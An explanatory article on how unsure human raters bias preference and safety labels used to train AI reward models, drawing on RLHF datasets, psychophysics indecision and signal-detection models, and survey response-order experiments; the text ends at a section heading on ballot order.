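# Directional bias from unsure raters in human feedback data

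## What happens to a label when the rater is unsure?

Developers train and test AI systems such as chatbots partly on the judgements of human raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers). A rater reads a prompt and one or more responses from a model, then records which response is better or whether the content is safe. On some items the rater cannot tell. If the task still requires an answer, the rater gives one, and it enters the data alongside the answers of raters who knew. Directional bias from unsure raters is any tendency of such answers to fall more often on one side than on the other.

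A patient asked doctors on the online platform HealthTap whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air collects under the skin. The doctor answered no. A collapsed lung usually causes the condition, the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs, and lung reduction is an elective operation for other purposes. A language model answered the same question by saying that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) prints the two answers side by side, though the study's participants read only one answer at a time.

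Suppose a labelling task shows the doctor's answer and the model's answer, asks which is better, and offers two buttons. A rater with no medical training may understand every sentence and still have no grounds for choosing. The doctor's answer is longer and more specific, while the model's sounds careful. The rater clicks one of them. Later a lung surgeon sees the same pair and confidently clicks the doctor's answer. If the first rater also clicked that answer, the two stored labels are identical. A rater is unsure about a particular item, and the same rater may easily judge two cover letters or two recipes.

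### From a click to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for training language models on such judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters judged the same output, the developers then combine their verdicts, for example by majority rule. They use the result to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so they depend on the same judgements.

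A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common layouts. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so the rater must name a winner, which is called a forced choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a forced choice with the stated aim of discouraging fence-sitting and making raters look harder at small differences. This makes sense for a close pair, two responses of nearly equal quality, because a second reading may turn up a difference. It is poorly suited to the surgery question, where the difference is large but a layperson can't detect it by rereading.

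Developers do give unsure raters some ways to skip a task or signal doubt. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference could skip tasks they could not rate effectively. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent labels per item on a six-step scale without a tie. They encouraged raters to search the web, forbade them to use AI tools, and told them to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Under that rule, raters would have skipped the surgery question. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) combined a forced choice with four grades of strength, the lowest of which was "negligibly better / unsure". That grade covers both a rater who sees two equal answers and one who cannot tell which is better.

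How often raters are unsure depends partly on what they may look up. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic told raters to reward honesty but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) told raters not to consult outside sources. Two recent medical projects instead let raters decline to judge some answers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) lets them skip an answer if they cannot judge its accuracy even after an internet search, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives physicians an "Abstain" label for answers outside their expertise.

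A safety label records a judgement that a prompt or response is safe or unsafe, or how harmful it is. Formats vary widely:

- Anthropic's raters, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, picked the more harmful of two responses.
- Meta sorted pairs by whether both responses were safe, both unsafe, or only the preferred one safe. It left out every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.
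- *DICES Dataset* (2023) put 16 or 24 safety questions to raters about each conversation, with "Unsure" among the possible answers. One "Yes" made a rater's overall verdict unsafe. With no "Yes", one "Unsure" made it unsure.
- Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 raters place 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather marked the harmless end and a request for help with child trafficking the harmful end. Raters filled in the range between according to their own values.

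"Safe" and "unsafe" mean the same thing for every item, so if raters lean toward "unsafe" when unsure, the bias accumulates across the dataset. In a preference label, however, "the first response" means only the one the interface showed first.

Reward models usually learn from preference labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores rA and rB, then

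P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from labels. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if the model scores it two points below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. If a pair has many labels and a share p of them favour A, the total is lowest when rA - rB = log(p/(1 - p)), which is zero when the labels are evenly split.

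The formula accounts for raters disagreeing when two responses are close in quality, but it has no term for raters who do not know which response is better. If a hundred laypeople split evenly on the surgery question, the correct answer and the misleading one receive the same fitted score.

### Random error and directional bias

Random errors fall equally often on either side, while directional bias makes errors fall more often on one side. Suppose ten raters see the surgery pair in the same order and none can judge it. A click on the first answer counts as +1 and a click on the second as -1. If each rater picks either answer with equal probability, the expected split is 5 to 5, which gives an average of 0. If they split 7 to 3 in favour of the first answer, the average is 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is 0 for the even split and log(7/3), about 0.85, for the 7-to-3 split.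 Ten well-informed raters who sincerely disagreed 7 to 3 would produce the same 0.85 gap.

Ten labels are too few to show whether unsure raters are choosing at random or favouring the first answer. Fair coins split 7 to 3 or wider, either way, about a third of the time. If a click on the first answer counts as +1 and a click on the second as −1, the average of a thousand coin-flip labels will usually lie within about 0.03 of zero, while the average from raters who each have a 70 per cent chance of clicking the first answer stays near 0.4. Extra labels reduce the scatter around the average but not the bias, so a directional bias looks more like a firm finding in a larger dataset.

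Filtering on agreement can remove most of the labels from unsure raters but leave the remaining ones more biased. Both HelpSteer teams averaged the three grades that agreed most on each item, rounded the result, and excluded items with an overall grade of zero from reward-model training. If three unsure raters each click "slightly better" for one side or the other, a two-to-one split averages a third of a point and rounds to zero, so only unanimous items remain. Three raters who choose at random all agree a quarter of the time, and favour each side equally often. If each rater instead has an independent 70 per cent chance of choosing the first response, all three agree 37 per cent of the time, and about 93 per cent of those unanimous labels favour the first response.

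Whether disagreement is random error depends on the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give three conditions under which it mostly is: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the interface captures those views without systematic distortion. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet all three. The surgery pair does not meet the second, because a layperson has no view about it.

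### Four states behind the same click

An unsure rater has read the item and tried to judge it but cannot tell which label is right. Sometimes this is because the rater lacks knowledge that someone else has, as with the surgery question, and sometimes because there is no right answer, as when two responses are interchangeable greetings. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply the term to AI training data. Psychologists have several competing models of how an unsure rater chooses a label.

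Raters with different values also produce split labels, though each rater may be quite certain. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The answer "1957" refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater can reasonably insist on either. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) uses the term "human label variation" only for legitimate disagreement of this kind, not for annotation error. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) set out to collect such disagreement by asking raters for their own opinions instead of giving them a rubric.

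Whether a label in such a split counts as a mistake depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. If raters extend the designers' judgement to new cases, a label is wrong when the designers would have decided otherwise. If raters supply evidence about a fact, a label is wrong when it doesn't match the fact. If raters have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public might, there may be no outside standard for calling their labels wrong. The surgery question clearly falls under the second role, but much safety labelling is harder to classify.

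Inattentive raters differ from unsure ones in that they could have judged the item but did not, because they misread the instructions or were clicking through to the end of a batch. Xu and colleagues class such labels as errors that better training, clearer guidelines or a better interface can reduce. Mistakes on easy items indicate inattention, because an unsure rater gets those right and falters only on items that are hard for that person.

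Raters who are confident but wrong are the hardest to catch. Someone who believes that lung surgery must help with any lung complaint will quickly choose the model's answer, rate it much better, and do the same next month. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. Anthropic saw something similar in 2022, when its raters often chose responses with broken web links. Such errors can bias the data in one direction, but an "unsure" button would not remove them, because these raters would never press it. Correcting these errors requires expert raters or fact-checking.

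The boundaries between these faults are not sharp. A rater may be half-informed, or may stop paying attention because the item is too hard. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that sorting real responses requires judging which fault is the main one.

### What a dataset records

Most datasets record only which response the rater chose. Even when raters give a graded answer, Lambert notes, developers commonly reduce it to a binary label before training the reward model. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or merge several raters' answers into one consensus label. Researchers therefore have to infer from indirect evidence that a rater was unsure, and each kind of evidence has another possible explanation.

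Ties are the most direct sign of an unsure rater, where the scale allows them, but a tie can mean either "equally good" or "no idea". Preference strength is also ambiguous, since "slightly better" may describe a small difference that the rater saw clearly or a large one that the rater barely saw. It also varies with training. HelpSteer3-Preference used two labelling companies and raises the possibility that one had taught its raters to give stronger verdicts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked for real disagreement, so it set aside the items on which every rater had recorded a tie or only a slight preference. Those items would be worth keeping in a study of unsure raters.

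Repeated answers carry more information than a single answer. If a rater sees the same pair a month later and switches sides, they probably weren't acting on a firm value or a firm false belief. But a rater who always clicks the first response when unsure will look consistent until someone swaps the order, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend varying the order and the wording as well as repeating items. Disagreement between different raters is weaker evidence that they were unsure, because people with different values will also disagree.

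Response time is the easiest sign of uncertainty to collect. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that faster choices often go with stronger preferences. Because some raters are slower and some items are longer, they compare times only within similar groups, such as the labels of a single rater. Even then, a long pause over the surgery question could mean doubt or a careful web search, and a very short one could mean that the rater was an expert or gave up.

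### The directions to test

Anyone claiming directional bias has to say which side unsure raters favour. Raters may choose a response more often because it came first, or because it came last. They may favour a suggested or default label when a machine proposes an answer and they only have to accept or correct it. In safety work, they may call content unsafe, or prefer a response that refuses the request over one that complies. With these biases, a rater unsure about the surgery question would click whichever answer came first, leave a pre-selected answer in place, or favour a reply that declined to give any medical advice.

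## Why would an unsure rater lean one way?

Psychologists have studied this question mainly with sights and sounds. A participant hears two faint tones, or sees two patches of light, and must report which was louder or brighter even when the difference is too small to notice. The experimenter knows the true difference and can repeat the task thousands of times, so a lean is much easier to measure than in comparisons of chatbot responses. Psychologists disagree about how the lean arises. Some think that people who cannot decide will guess, and pick one side more often. Others think that people always decide, but demand less evidence for one side.

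### Guessing inside an undecided band

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, give the guessing account a precise form. They wrote it for simple stimuli such as lines and tones, but the steps also fit a rater who compares two responses:

1. The rater forms an impression of each response, S1 for the first and S2 for the second. Impressions fluctuate, so a second reading of the same text might leave a slightly better or worse one. Each impression follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean that depends on the response.
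2. The rater feels the difference D = S2 - S1. Its variance is 2, because the two fluctuations add up. Its mean is the quality gap as this rater perceives it.
3. Two boundaries divide the scale of D. Below the lower boundary the rater judges the first response better, and above the upper boundary the second. Between the boundaries the rater is undecided.
4. If the task forces a choice, an undecided rater guesses, and may guess "first" more or less than half the time.

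If g is the share of guesses that go to "first", then

P("first") = P(D below the band) + g × P(D inside the band)

The mean of D depends on what the rater can perceive. On the surgery question, a lung surgeon perceives a large difference, so D almost never falls inside the band. For a layperson, the mean may be close to zero. A rater with a firm false belief has a mean on the wrong side of zero and gives the wrong answer without guessing.

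In the model, bias can come from boundaries at unequal distances from zero as well as from uneven guessing. If the boundaries are at -0.5 and 1.5, the rater needs a difference of 0.5 to choose the first response but 1.5 to choose the second. Even with evenly split guesses, this rater picks the first of two equal responses 60.9 per cent of the time. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also include error rates for pressing the wrong key and similar slips, which keeps such slips separate from indecision.

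García-Pérez (2014) argues in *Does time ever fly or slow down?* that people have a limited ability to tell a small difference from none, which is the reason for assuming a band. If they could feel every difference, they would never answer "same" when an experimenter asks whether two stimuli are the same or different. People do answer "same", so the usual theory of such tasks includes a band. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana find it inconsistent to drop the band when an experimenter asks which stimulus is greater. They add that experimenters routinely tell participants to guess when uncertain, which would make little sense if participants were never uncertain.

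### Deciding with a shifted cut-off

In signal detection theory, the standard account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence, the rater has a single cut-off on the scale of D instead of a band, and picks the first response whenever D falls below it. An even-handed rater puts the cut-off at zero. A rater with a cut-off at 0.5 picks the first response even when the second seems better by up to half a point. This rater may well feel unsure when D is close to the cut-off, but still answers from the felt difference rather than guessing.

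The two accounts predict very similar choices. For example, suppose a rater guesses whenever D is between -1 and 1, and guesses "first" 70 per cent of the time. When two responses seem equally good on average, D has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. It falls below -1 in 24.0 per cent of comparisons and inside the band in 52.0 per cent, so the rater chooses "first" in 24.0 + 0.7 × 52.0 = 60.4 per cent. This is 10.4 points more than the 50 per cent expected if the guesses were evenly split.

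This excess shrinks as the gap widens, because fewer comparisons end in a guess. If the second response seems better by 2 on average, D falls inside the band 22.3 per cent of the time and the excess is 4.5 points. If it seems better by 4, the excess is 0.3 points.

A lean that fades on easy comparisons does not prove that the rater is guessing, because the lean also fades in a model with no band and a single cut-off at 0.373. Compared with a cut-off at zero, the rater in this model chooses "first" 10.4 percentage points more often when the responses are equal, 4.6 points more often when the second is better by 2, and 0.3 points more often when it is better by 4.

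Researchers can't observe the excess directly, because they don't know how an even-handed version of the same rater would have answered. They see only how often the rater chose "first", and those percentages do seem to separate the accounts. When the second response is better by 2, the rater with the band chooses "first" 17.3 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for the rater with the cut-off. But this comparison assumes that both raters' impressions fluctuate by the same amount, which the researchers don't know either. If the standard deviation of D is 1.66 instead of 1.41, a cut-off at 0.44 nearly reproduces the band's percentages:

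| Quality gap as the rater perceives it | Band from -1 to 1, 70% of guesses "first" | Cut-off 0.373, standard deviation 1.41 | Cut-off 0.44, standard deviation 1.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First better by 2 | 91.6% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Equal | 60.4% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Second better by 2 | 17.3% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Second better by 4 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

After this adjustment, the band and the cut-off never differ by more than about 1.5 points. Detecting a difference that small would take well over a thousand labels at a single quality gap, and the researchers would need to know the gap.

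Real data show the same ambiguity. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana refitted several published forced-choice experiments with and without a band. The fitted curves were nearly identical, but the estimates of what the participants had perceived differed. In one experiment, two people compared vertical lines with a horizontal line. Orientation is known to affect how long a line looks, yet a model that assumed no such effect fitted the forced-choice data almost equally well when it included a band, but not when it lacked one.

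Similarly, a developer cannot tell from binary choices alone whether raters prefer a response or lean towards the position in which it appears. The answer depends on how the developer assumes raters choose when they are unsure.

### How common is the lean?

Both accounts predict that accuracy will depend on whether the better response comes first or second. In the worked example with the band, the rater correctly picks a response that is better by 2 in 91.6 per cent of comparisons when it comes first, but in only 82.7 per cent when it comes second. Psychologists call this difference interval bias when the two items are presented one after the other.

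Researchers long used forced choice because they believed it avoids bias. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and found little evidence for that belief. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), another reanalysis of published data, describes order effects as strong and prevalent. People who have to choose an answer can still favour one of the options.

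In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise* (Amitay, Guiraud and colleagues, 2013), listeners heard three tones in a row and had to pick the odd one out. The tones were physically identical, so there was no right answer, but the listeners did not know this. The 17 listeners, with 800 trials planned for each, chose the first tone 37.65 per cent of the time, the second 33.75 per cent and the third 28.60 per cent. Fifteen of them favoured some position, although individuals varied considerably.

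On a random third of trials, listeners received feedback that they were right. This feedback favoured neither position, so it does not explain the lean. Most listeners also switched between answers more often than chance would predict. A rater who dislikes repeating an answer several times in a row might also do this, and a simple count of "first" and "second" clicks would not reveal it.

Of the twenty people Amitay and colleagues originally recruited, only one reported hearing no differences between the sounds. The others believed they had heard real differences, and their brains' electrical activity varied with the tone they chose. Their impressions of the identical tones evidently varied enough for them to choose one. This fits the idea that people usually feel some difference they can act on, even when no external difference exists. So raters may not always know when their labels have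 no basis.

Unsure people can lean in different directions, so the overall preference for the first tone doesn't show that people generally prefer whatever comes first. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed data from three people who detected faint visual patterns. One leaned one way, another leaned the opposite way, and the third showed no lean. If raters differ like this, a project may have many biased raters and still show a small average bias. It may also end up with a large bias if a few people who lean the same way do most of the work.

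Even one person's lean can change from trial to trial. In a subset of the data in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, participants as a whole showed almost no bias toward either interval. But after correctly answering "interval 1", they found 58.6 per cent of the targets that appeared in the first interval and 43.5 per cent of those in the second. After correctly answering "interval 2", they found 37.9 and 58.0 per cent respectively. They tended to repeat an answer that had just been correct and to switch from one that had just been wrong, and these shifts nearly cancelled out overall.

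### Do people guess, or do they shift the cut-off?

The best support for the guessing explanation comes from experiments that recorded indecision, which a forced choice normally hides. In *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010), the psychologists who developed the indecision model tested it on a detection task in which participants marked their guesses. Interval bias was no longer observable once the guesses were separated out. Their 2011 reanalysis of other data with an undecided option also favoured the model. These results are consistent with people leaning one way only when they guess.

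Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, showed people a striped patch for a tenth of a second at a slight tilt from horizontal. Participants imagined a reference point to the right on some trials and to the left on others, and pressed "up" or "down" to report which way the patch pointed relative to it. A patch that tilts clockwise points down on the right but up on the left. Someone who sees every patch as slightly rotated will therefore switch keys when the reference changes sides, while someone who favours the "up" key will keep pressing it.

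This design separates a sensory bias, which affects what a person sees, from a decisional bias, which affects what the person answers. Of 32 participants across two experiments, 30 had a sensory bias and 15 had a decisional one. In the first experiment, the sensory biases were about three times as large as the decisional ones. Raters could have both kinds. The first response might seem better because the rater read it with a fresh mind, or the rater might just prefer the left-hand button. Asking which response is worse would, in principle, distinguish the two. A rater who thinks the first response is better would now choose the second, while a rater who favours the left-hand button would still click it.

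Linares and colleagues compared the two accounts on the 19 sets of responses that showed a decisional bias. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the shifted cut-off fitted better in all but one. Since the indecision model has two more parameters, they also tried a simpler version of it with boundaries at equal distances from zero, and the shifted cut-off fitted better in all 19. Adding a tendency to press one key regardless of the evidence did not improve the fit for anyone. The task differs from preference labelling in an important way, because participants judged a single patch against their own sense of horizontal instead of comparing two items.

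Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, did use a comparison. Three people each completed 9,900 trials in which a black disk and a white disk appeared one after the other in visual noise, and reported the order. From how random specks affected each person's answers, they worked out which parts of the image that person relied on. This let them estimate the evidence in each interval on every trial, instead of inferring it from an average.

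If people guess whenever the evidence falls inside a band, their answers should change little as the evidence moves across it, and a graph of the answers should flatten in the middle. Pritchett and Murray saw no flattening, and their best estimate of the band's width was zero for all three people. They could not rule out a narrow band, because measurement error would have hidden it. A second set of data, from nine people who compared disks side by side, was inconclusive. The participants who showed no band had also been told after every trial whether they were right, which gave them thousands of chances to learn the best strategy, while a layperson who labels the surgery question gets no such feedback.

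In *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) asked participants to judge whether the middle of three dots sat above or below the line through the other two. In one condition participants guessed as usual when unsure, and in another they deliberately answered "up" whenever unsure. Answering "up" when unsure shifted the whole response curve sideways, including the answers to fairly large displacements, but did not significantly change its slope.

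The sideways shift alone does not show which account is right, because in the indecision model a rater who sends every guess to "up" behaves exactly like one with a cut-off at the edge of the band. The slope is more informative. In the worked example above, raising the share of "first" guesses from 70 to 100 per cent would steepen the curve about as much as reducing the standard deviation from 1.66 to 1.41. The slope did not clearly change, which suggests that the band was narrow or absent, although a small change could have escaped notice. Morgan and colleagues also point out that a real change in perception would have produced the same shift, so a researcher who saw only the curve could not have known that the participants were following a rule.

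For quick, well-practised judgements of simple stimuli, then, the shifted cut-off has somewhat better support than guessing. Text may be different, because a layperson may not sense any difference to act on in the surgery question. Guessing seems more plausible there than in a task about tilted stripes. The distinction matters in practice because an "unsure" button can give raters an alternative to guessing but does not by itself move a cut-off.

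### When leaning is the sensible choice

A shifted cut-off need not be a fault. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling on a day when it rains is a missed detection. A commuter who dislikes getting wet more than driving unnecessarily should drive on some mornings when rain is unlikely.

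Safety labels involve the same kind of choice. A rater who flags safe content as unsafe raises a false alarm, and a rater who passes harmful content misses a harm. Let p be the rater's probability that the content is harmful. Give a false alarm a cost of 1, a missed harm a cost of k, and a correct label no cost. Flagging is wrong only if the content is safe, so its expected cost is 1 - p. Passing is wrong only if the content is harmful, so its expected cost is kp. Flagging is cheaper when

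kp > 1 - p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + k)

If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the rater should flag anything that is more likely harmful than not. If missing a harm is four times as bad as flagging safe content, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and the rater should flag some content that is probably safe.

Suppose a rater treats a missed harm as nine times as bad as a false alarm (k = 9) and correctly gives each of a hundred items a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. Passing them all would miss about 20 harms, for a penalty of 180. Flagging them all would raise about 80 false alarms, for a penalty of 80, so the rater should flag them all. About 80 labels will then be wrong in the same direction, even though the rater's estimates were accurate.

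The same penalties for mistakes make raters who know less lean more strongly. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the general formula for the best cut-off, based on how common each kind of item is and the gains and losses from each answer. When safe and harmful items are equally common, the cut-off should move by ln(k)/d′ towards flagging. The term d′ ("d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the rater's average evidence for the two kinds of item, and it measures how well the rater can tell them apart.

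With k = 4, a well-informed rater with a d′ of 3 should move the cut-off by about 0.46, and will then flag 15 per cent of the safe items and miss 2.5 per cent of the harmful ones. A rater with a d′ of 1 should move it by about 1.39, and will flag 81 per cent of the safe items and miss 3 per cent of the harmful ones. If the two errors were equally bad, the less informed rater would flag about 31 per cent of the safe items and miss about 31 per cent of the harmful ones. This rater makes many errors because the evidence is weak, and most of them are wrongly flagged safe items because missing a harmful item is treated as worse.

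Expectations can also shift a decision. In *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?*, Puri, Hinder and Heathcote (2023) told participants before each trial that an arrow had a 70 per cent chance of pointing in a given direction. Although the arrow was easy to see, participants took longer to respond correctly when it contradicted the forecast. In the best-fitting model, part of this delay came from a change in how much evidence they required for each response.

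A rater who believes that a machine's suggested labels are right 70 per cent of the time, and has no other evidence, does best by accepting every suggestion. This gives 70 per cent accuracy, whereas accepting a random 70 per cent of the suggestions and rejecting the rest gives 58 per cent. Even if the belief is accurate, every error is then in the direction of the suggestion. Similarly, a rater who believes that a batch comes from users trying to provoke bad behaviour has reason to expect harm.

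Under the cost rule, unsure raters can lean towards calling content safe or unsafe, depending on the value of k they perceive. This may not match the harm to users or the cost to the developer. If a supervisor criticises missed harms but never checks false alarms, k is high and the rater should flag freely. If the labelling company rejects work from people who flag too much, k may fall below 1. At k = 0.25, the rater should flag only content with more than an 80 per cent chance of being harmful, and the errors of unsure raters will mostly be missed harms.

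The same reasoning applies to choosing between a refusal and a possibly dangerous answer. A rater who fears endorsing a dangerous answer will choose the refusal even when harm is fairly unlikely, while a rater who thinks needless refusals are worse will choose the answer unless harm is fairly likely. A preference for the first or second position is harder to explain by the consequences of errors, because wrongly choosing the first response is normally no worse than wrongly choosing the second. Raters may still favour one position to save effort, for instance by settling for the first acceptable response and barely reading the other.

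## What do surveys, elections and taste tests show?

Survey researchers have long studied people who settle for the first acceptable answer. In their experiments, thousands of people choose between opinions, candidates or foods, which is closer to preference labelling than judging tones or tilted stripes is. Few of these experiments record who was unsure, so the evidence that people favour one direction is much stronger than the evidence that uncertainty causes this bias.

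### Answers without an opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews that asked the same people the same policy questions at different times. According to a summary by Ghafouri and colleagues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero for many people and many issues. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Even sophisticated people answer without an opinion when they have never considered the question.

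People's answers can be uncorrelated over time and still lean in one direction, so a lack of correlation doesn't favour random error over directional bias. Suppose that people with no opinion each have a 70 per cent chance of saying "yes" whenever an interviewer asks. Their first answer doesn't help predict their second, so the correlation is zero, but about 70 per cent say "yes" in each interview.

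Questions about fictitious issues show more directly that people answer questions they know nothing about. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported asking residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. They may have guessed what such a law would do and answered from their general view of government, so an uneven split between support and opposition would not prove that they favoured one answer for its own sake.

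### The direction of each shortcut

Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher, developed the theory that many such answers come from satisficing, giving an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, divide careful answering into four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory, combining the results into a judgement and reporting it. Someone who satisfices may go through all four steps but look mainly for reasons to accept an option, and stop once one seems acceptable. The theory predicts more satisficing when the question is hard, and when the person has less skill at such tasks or little motivation.

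Each shortcut has a predicted direction:

- People who read a list pick options near the top.
- People who hear the options read aloud pick the last ones.
- People who have to agree or disagree with a statement agree. Survey researchers call this acquiescence.
- People who can choose to leave things as they are choose the status quo.

Respondents may also avoid answers that bring extra questions. Krosnick's list of shortcuts also includes a mental coin toss, which favors no answer, so satisficing doesn't always produce a bias.

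Satisficing is closer to inattention than to being unsure, but the theory suggests that unsure raters will do it more often, because a question they can't answer takes more effort.

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, explain why people should tend to favor the first options when they read a list and the last when they hear it. Readers think hardest about the first options, which also set the standard for judging the rest, and are still occupied with them when they reach the later ones. Listeners think longest about the last option because the interviewer moves on too quickly for them to dwell on the first. They expected the effect on readers to be strongest when the list is long and several options seem almost equally good.

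Acquiescence has the same proposed cause, since people who look for reasons to accept a statement will often find one. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. About six in ten agreed. Nearly six in ten of those who heard the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame, also agreed. The two groups were similar, so some people would evidently have agreed with either statement. The totals do not show whether those people were unsure, polite or inattentive.

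### Response order in surveys

Krosnick and Alwin tested their prediction for written lists in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. The analysis covered 905 people who saw the standard order and 446 who saw the reverse. Good manners came first in the standard order, and 26.4 per cent of people who saw it there chose it, compared with 10.1 per cent of those who saw it last. Honesty fell from 65.7 to 48.4 per cent when it moved from third place to eleventh. Consideration for others rose from 24.9 to 39.5 per cent when it moved from eleventh place to third.

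The same people then chose the three least desirable qualities, and this time order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because people already knew the list and had fewer options left to consider. A second reading might similarly reduce a rater's lean.

The effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. In that group, all six qualities at the ends of the list shifted significantly, compared with only one among people with some college education and larger vocabularies. The groups differed in size, which explains part of the contrast, but four of the six shifts were also substantially larger in the less educated group. The survey did not assign the cards purely at random, and people who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

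Schooling and vocabulary indicate how easily someone can handle a long list of words, not whether that person is unsure how much honesty matters. The experiment is therefore good evidence for satisficing, but only indirect evidence that uncertainty increases the lean.

There is much more evidence on spoken questions. Holbrook and colleagues analysed 548 experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, and about half of the respondents, chosen at random, heard them in reverse order. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last instead of first. People significantly favoured the last option in 19.2 per cent of the experiments, the first in 1.8 per cent, and neither in the rest.

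A shift of 2.19 points means that the last option received about 51.1 per cent of the answers instead of 50. Everyone could have favoured the last option slightly, or a few people could have favoured it strongly. For example, the shift would be the same if 5.5 per cent of respondents had no opinion and chose the last option 70 per cent of the time, while everyone else ignored the order.

The shift was larger for questions with more sentences, longer sentences and longer words, but mainly among people with less education. Among people with at least some college, this kind of difficulty made no detectable difference. Their average shift was 0.57 points, compared with 2.89 for people who had not finished high school. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as the first support for the theory's prediction that difficulty and ability interact.

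This is the closest the survey experiments come to showing that uncertainty increases the bias. But how hard a question is to understand doesn't determine how hard it is to judge. The surgery question is short and plain, yet a layperson cannot answer it. The analysis also left out respondents who volunteered "don't know", who were among the most clearly unsure.

An earlier reanalysis had found larger order effects among older people, but in the Gallup data the shift was 2.21 points for people under 65 and 2.07 for older people. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that the earlier result reflected education rather than age, because older Americans in the 1970s had less schooling than younger ones. The shift grew as an interview went on, by about 0.03 points for each earlier question. This pattern disappeared among questions with 20 or fewer before them, which may explain why a previous study of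 shorter surveys did not find it.

The usual effect was weaker for questions that seemed complete before the options came, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?" followed by "Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" The shift was about 1.5 points smaller than for questions that told people to wait for the options. Some respondents may have formed an answer early and accepted the first option that matched it. If so, the direction of the lean depends on which option people consider first as well as on the order of presentation.

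### Does ballot order matter more when voters know less?

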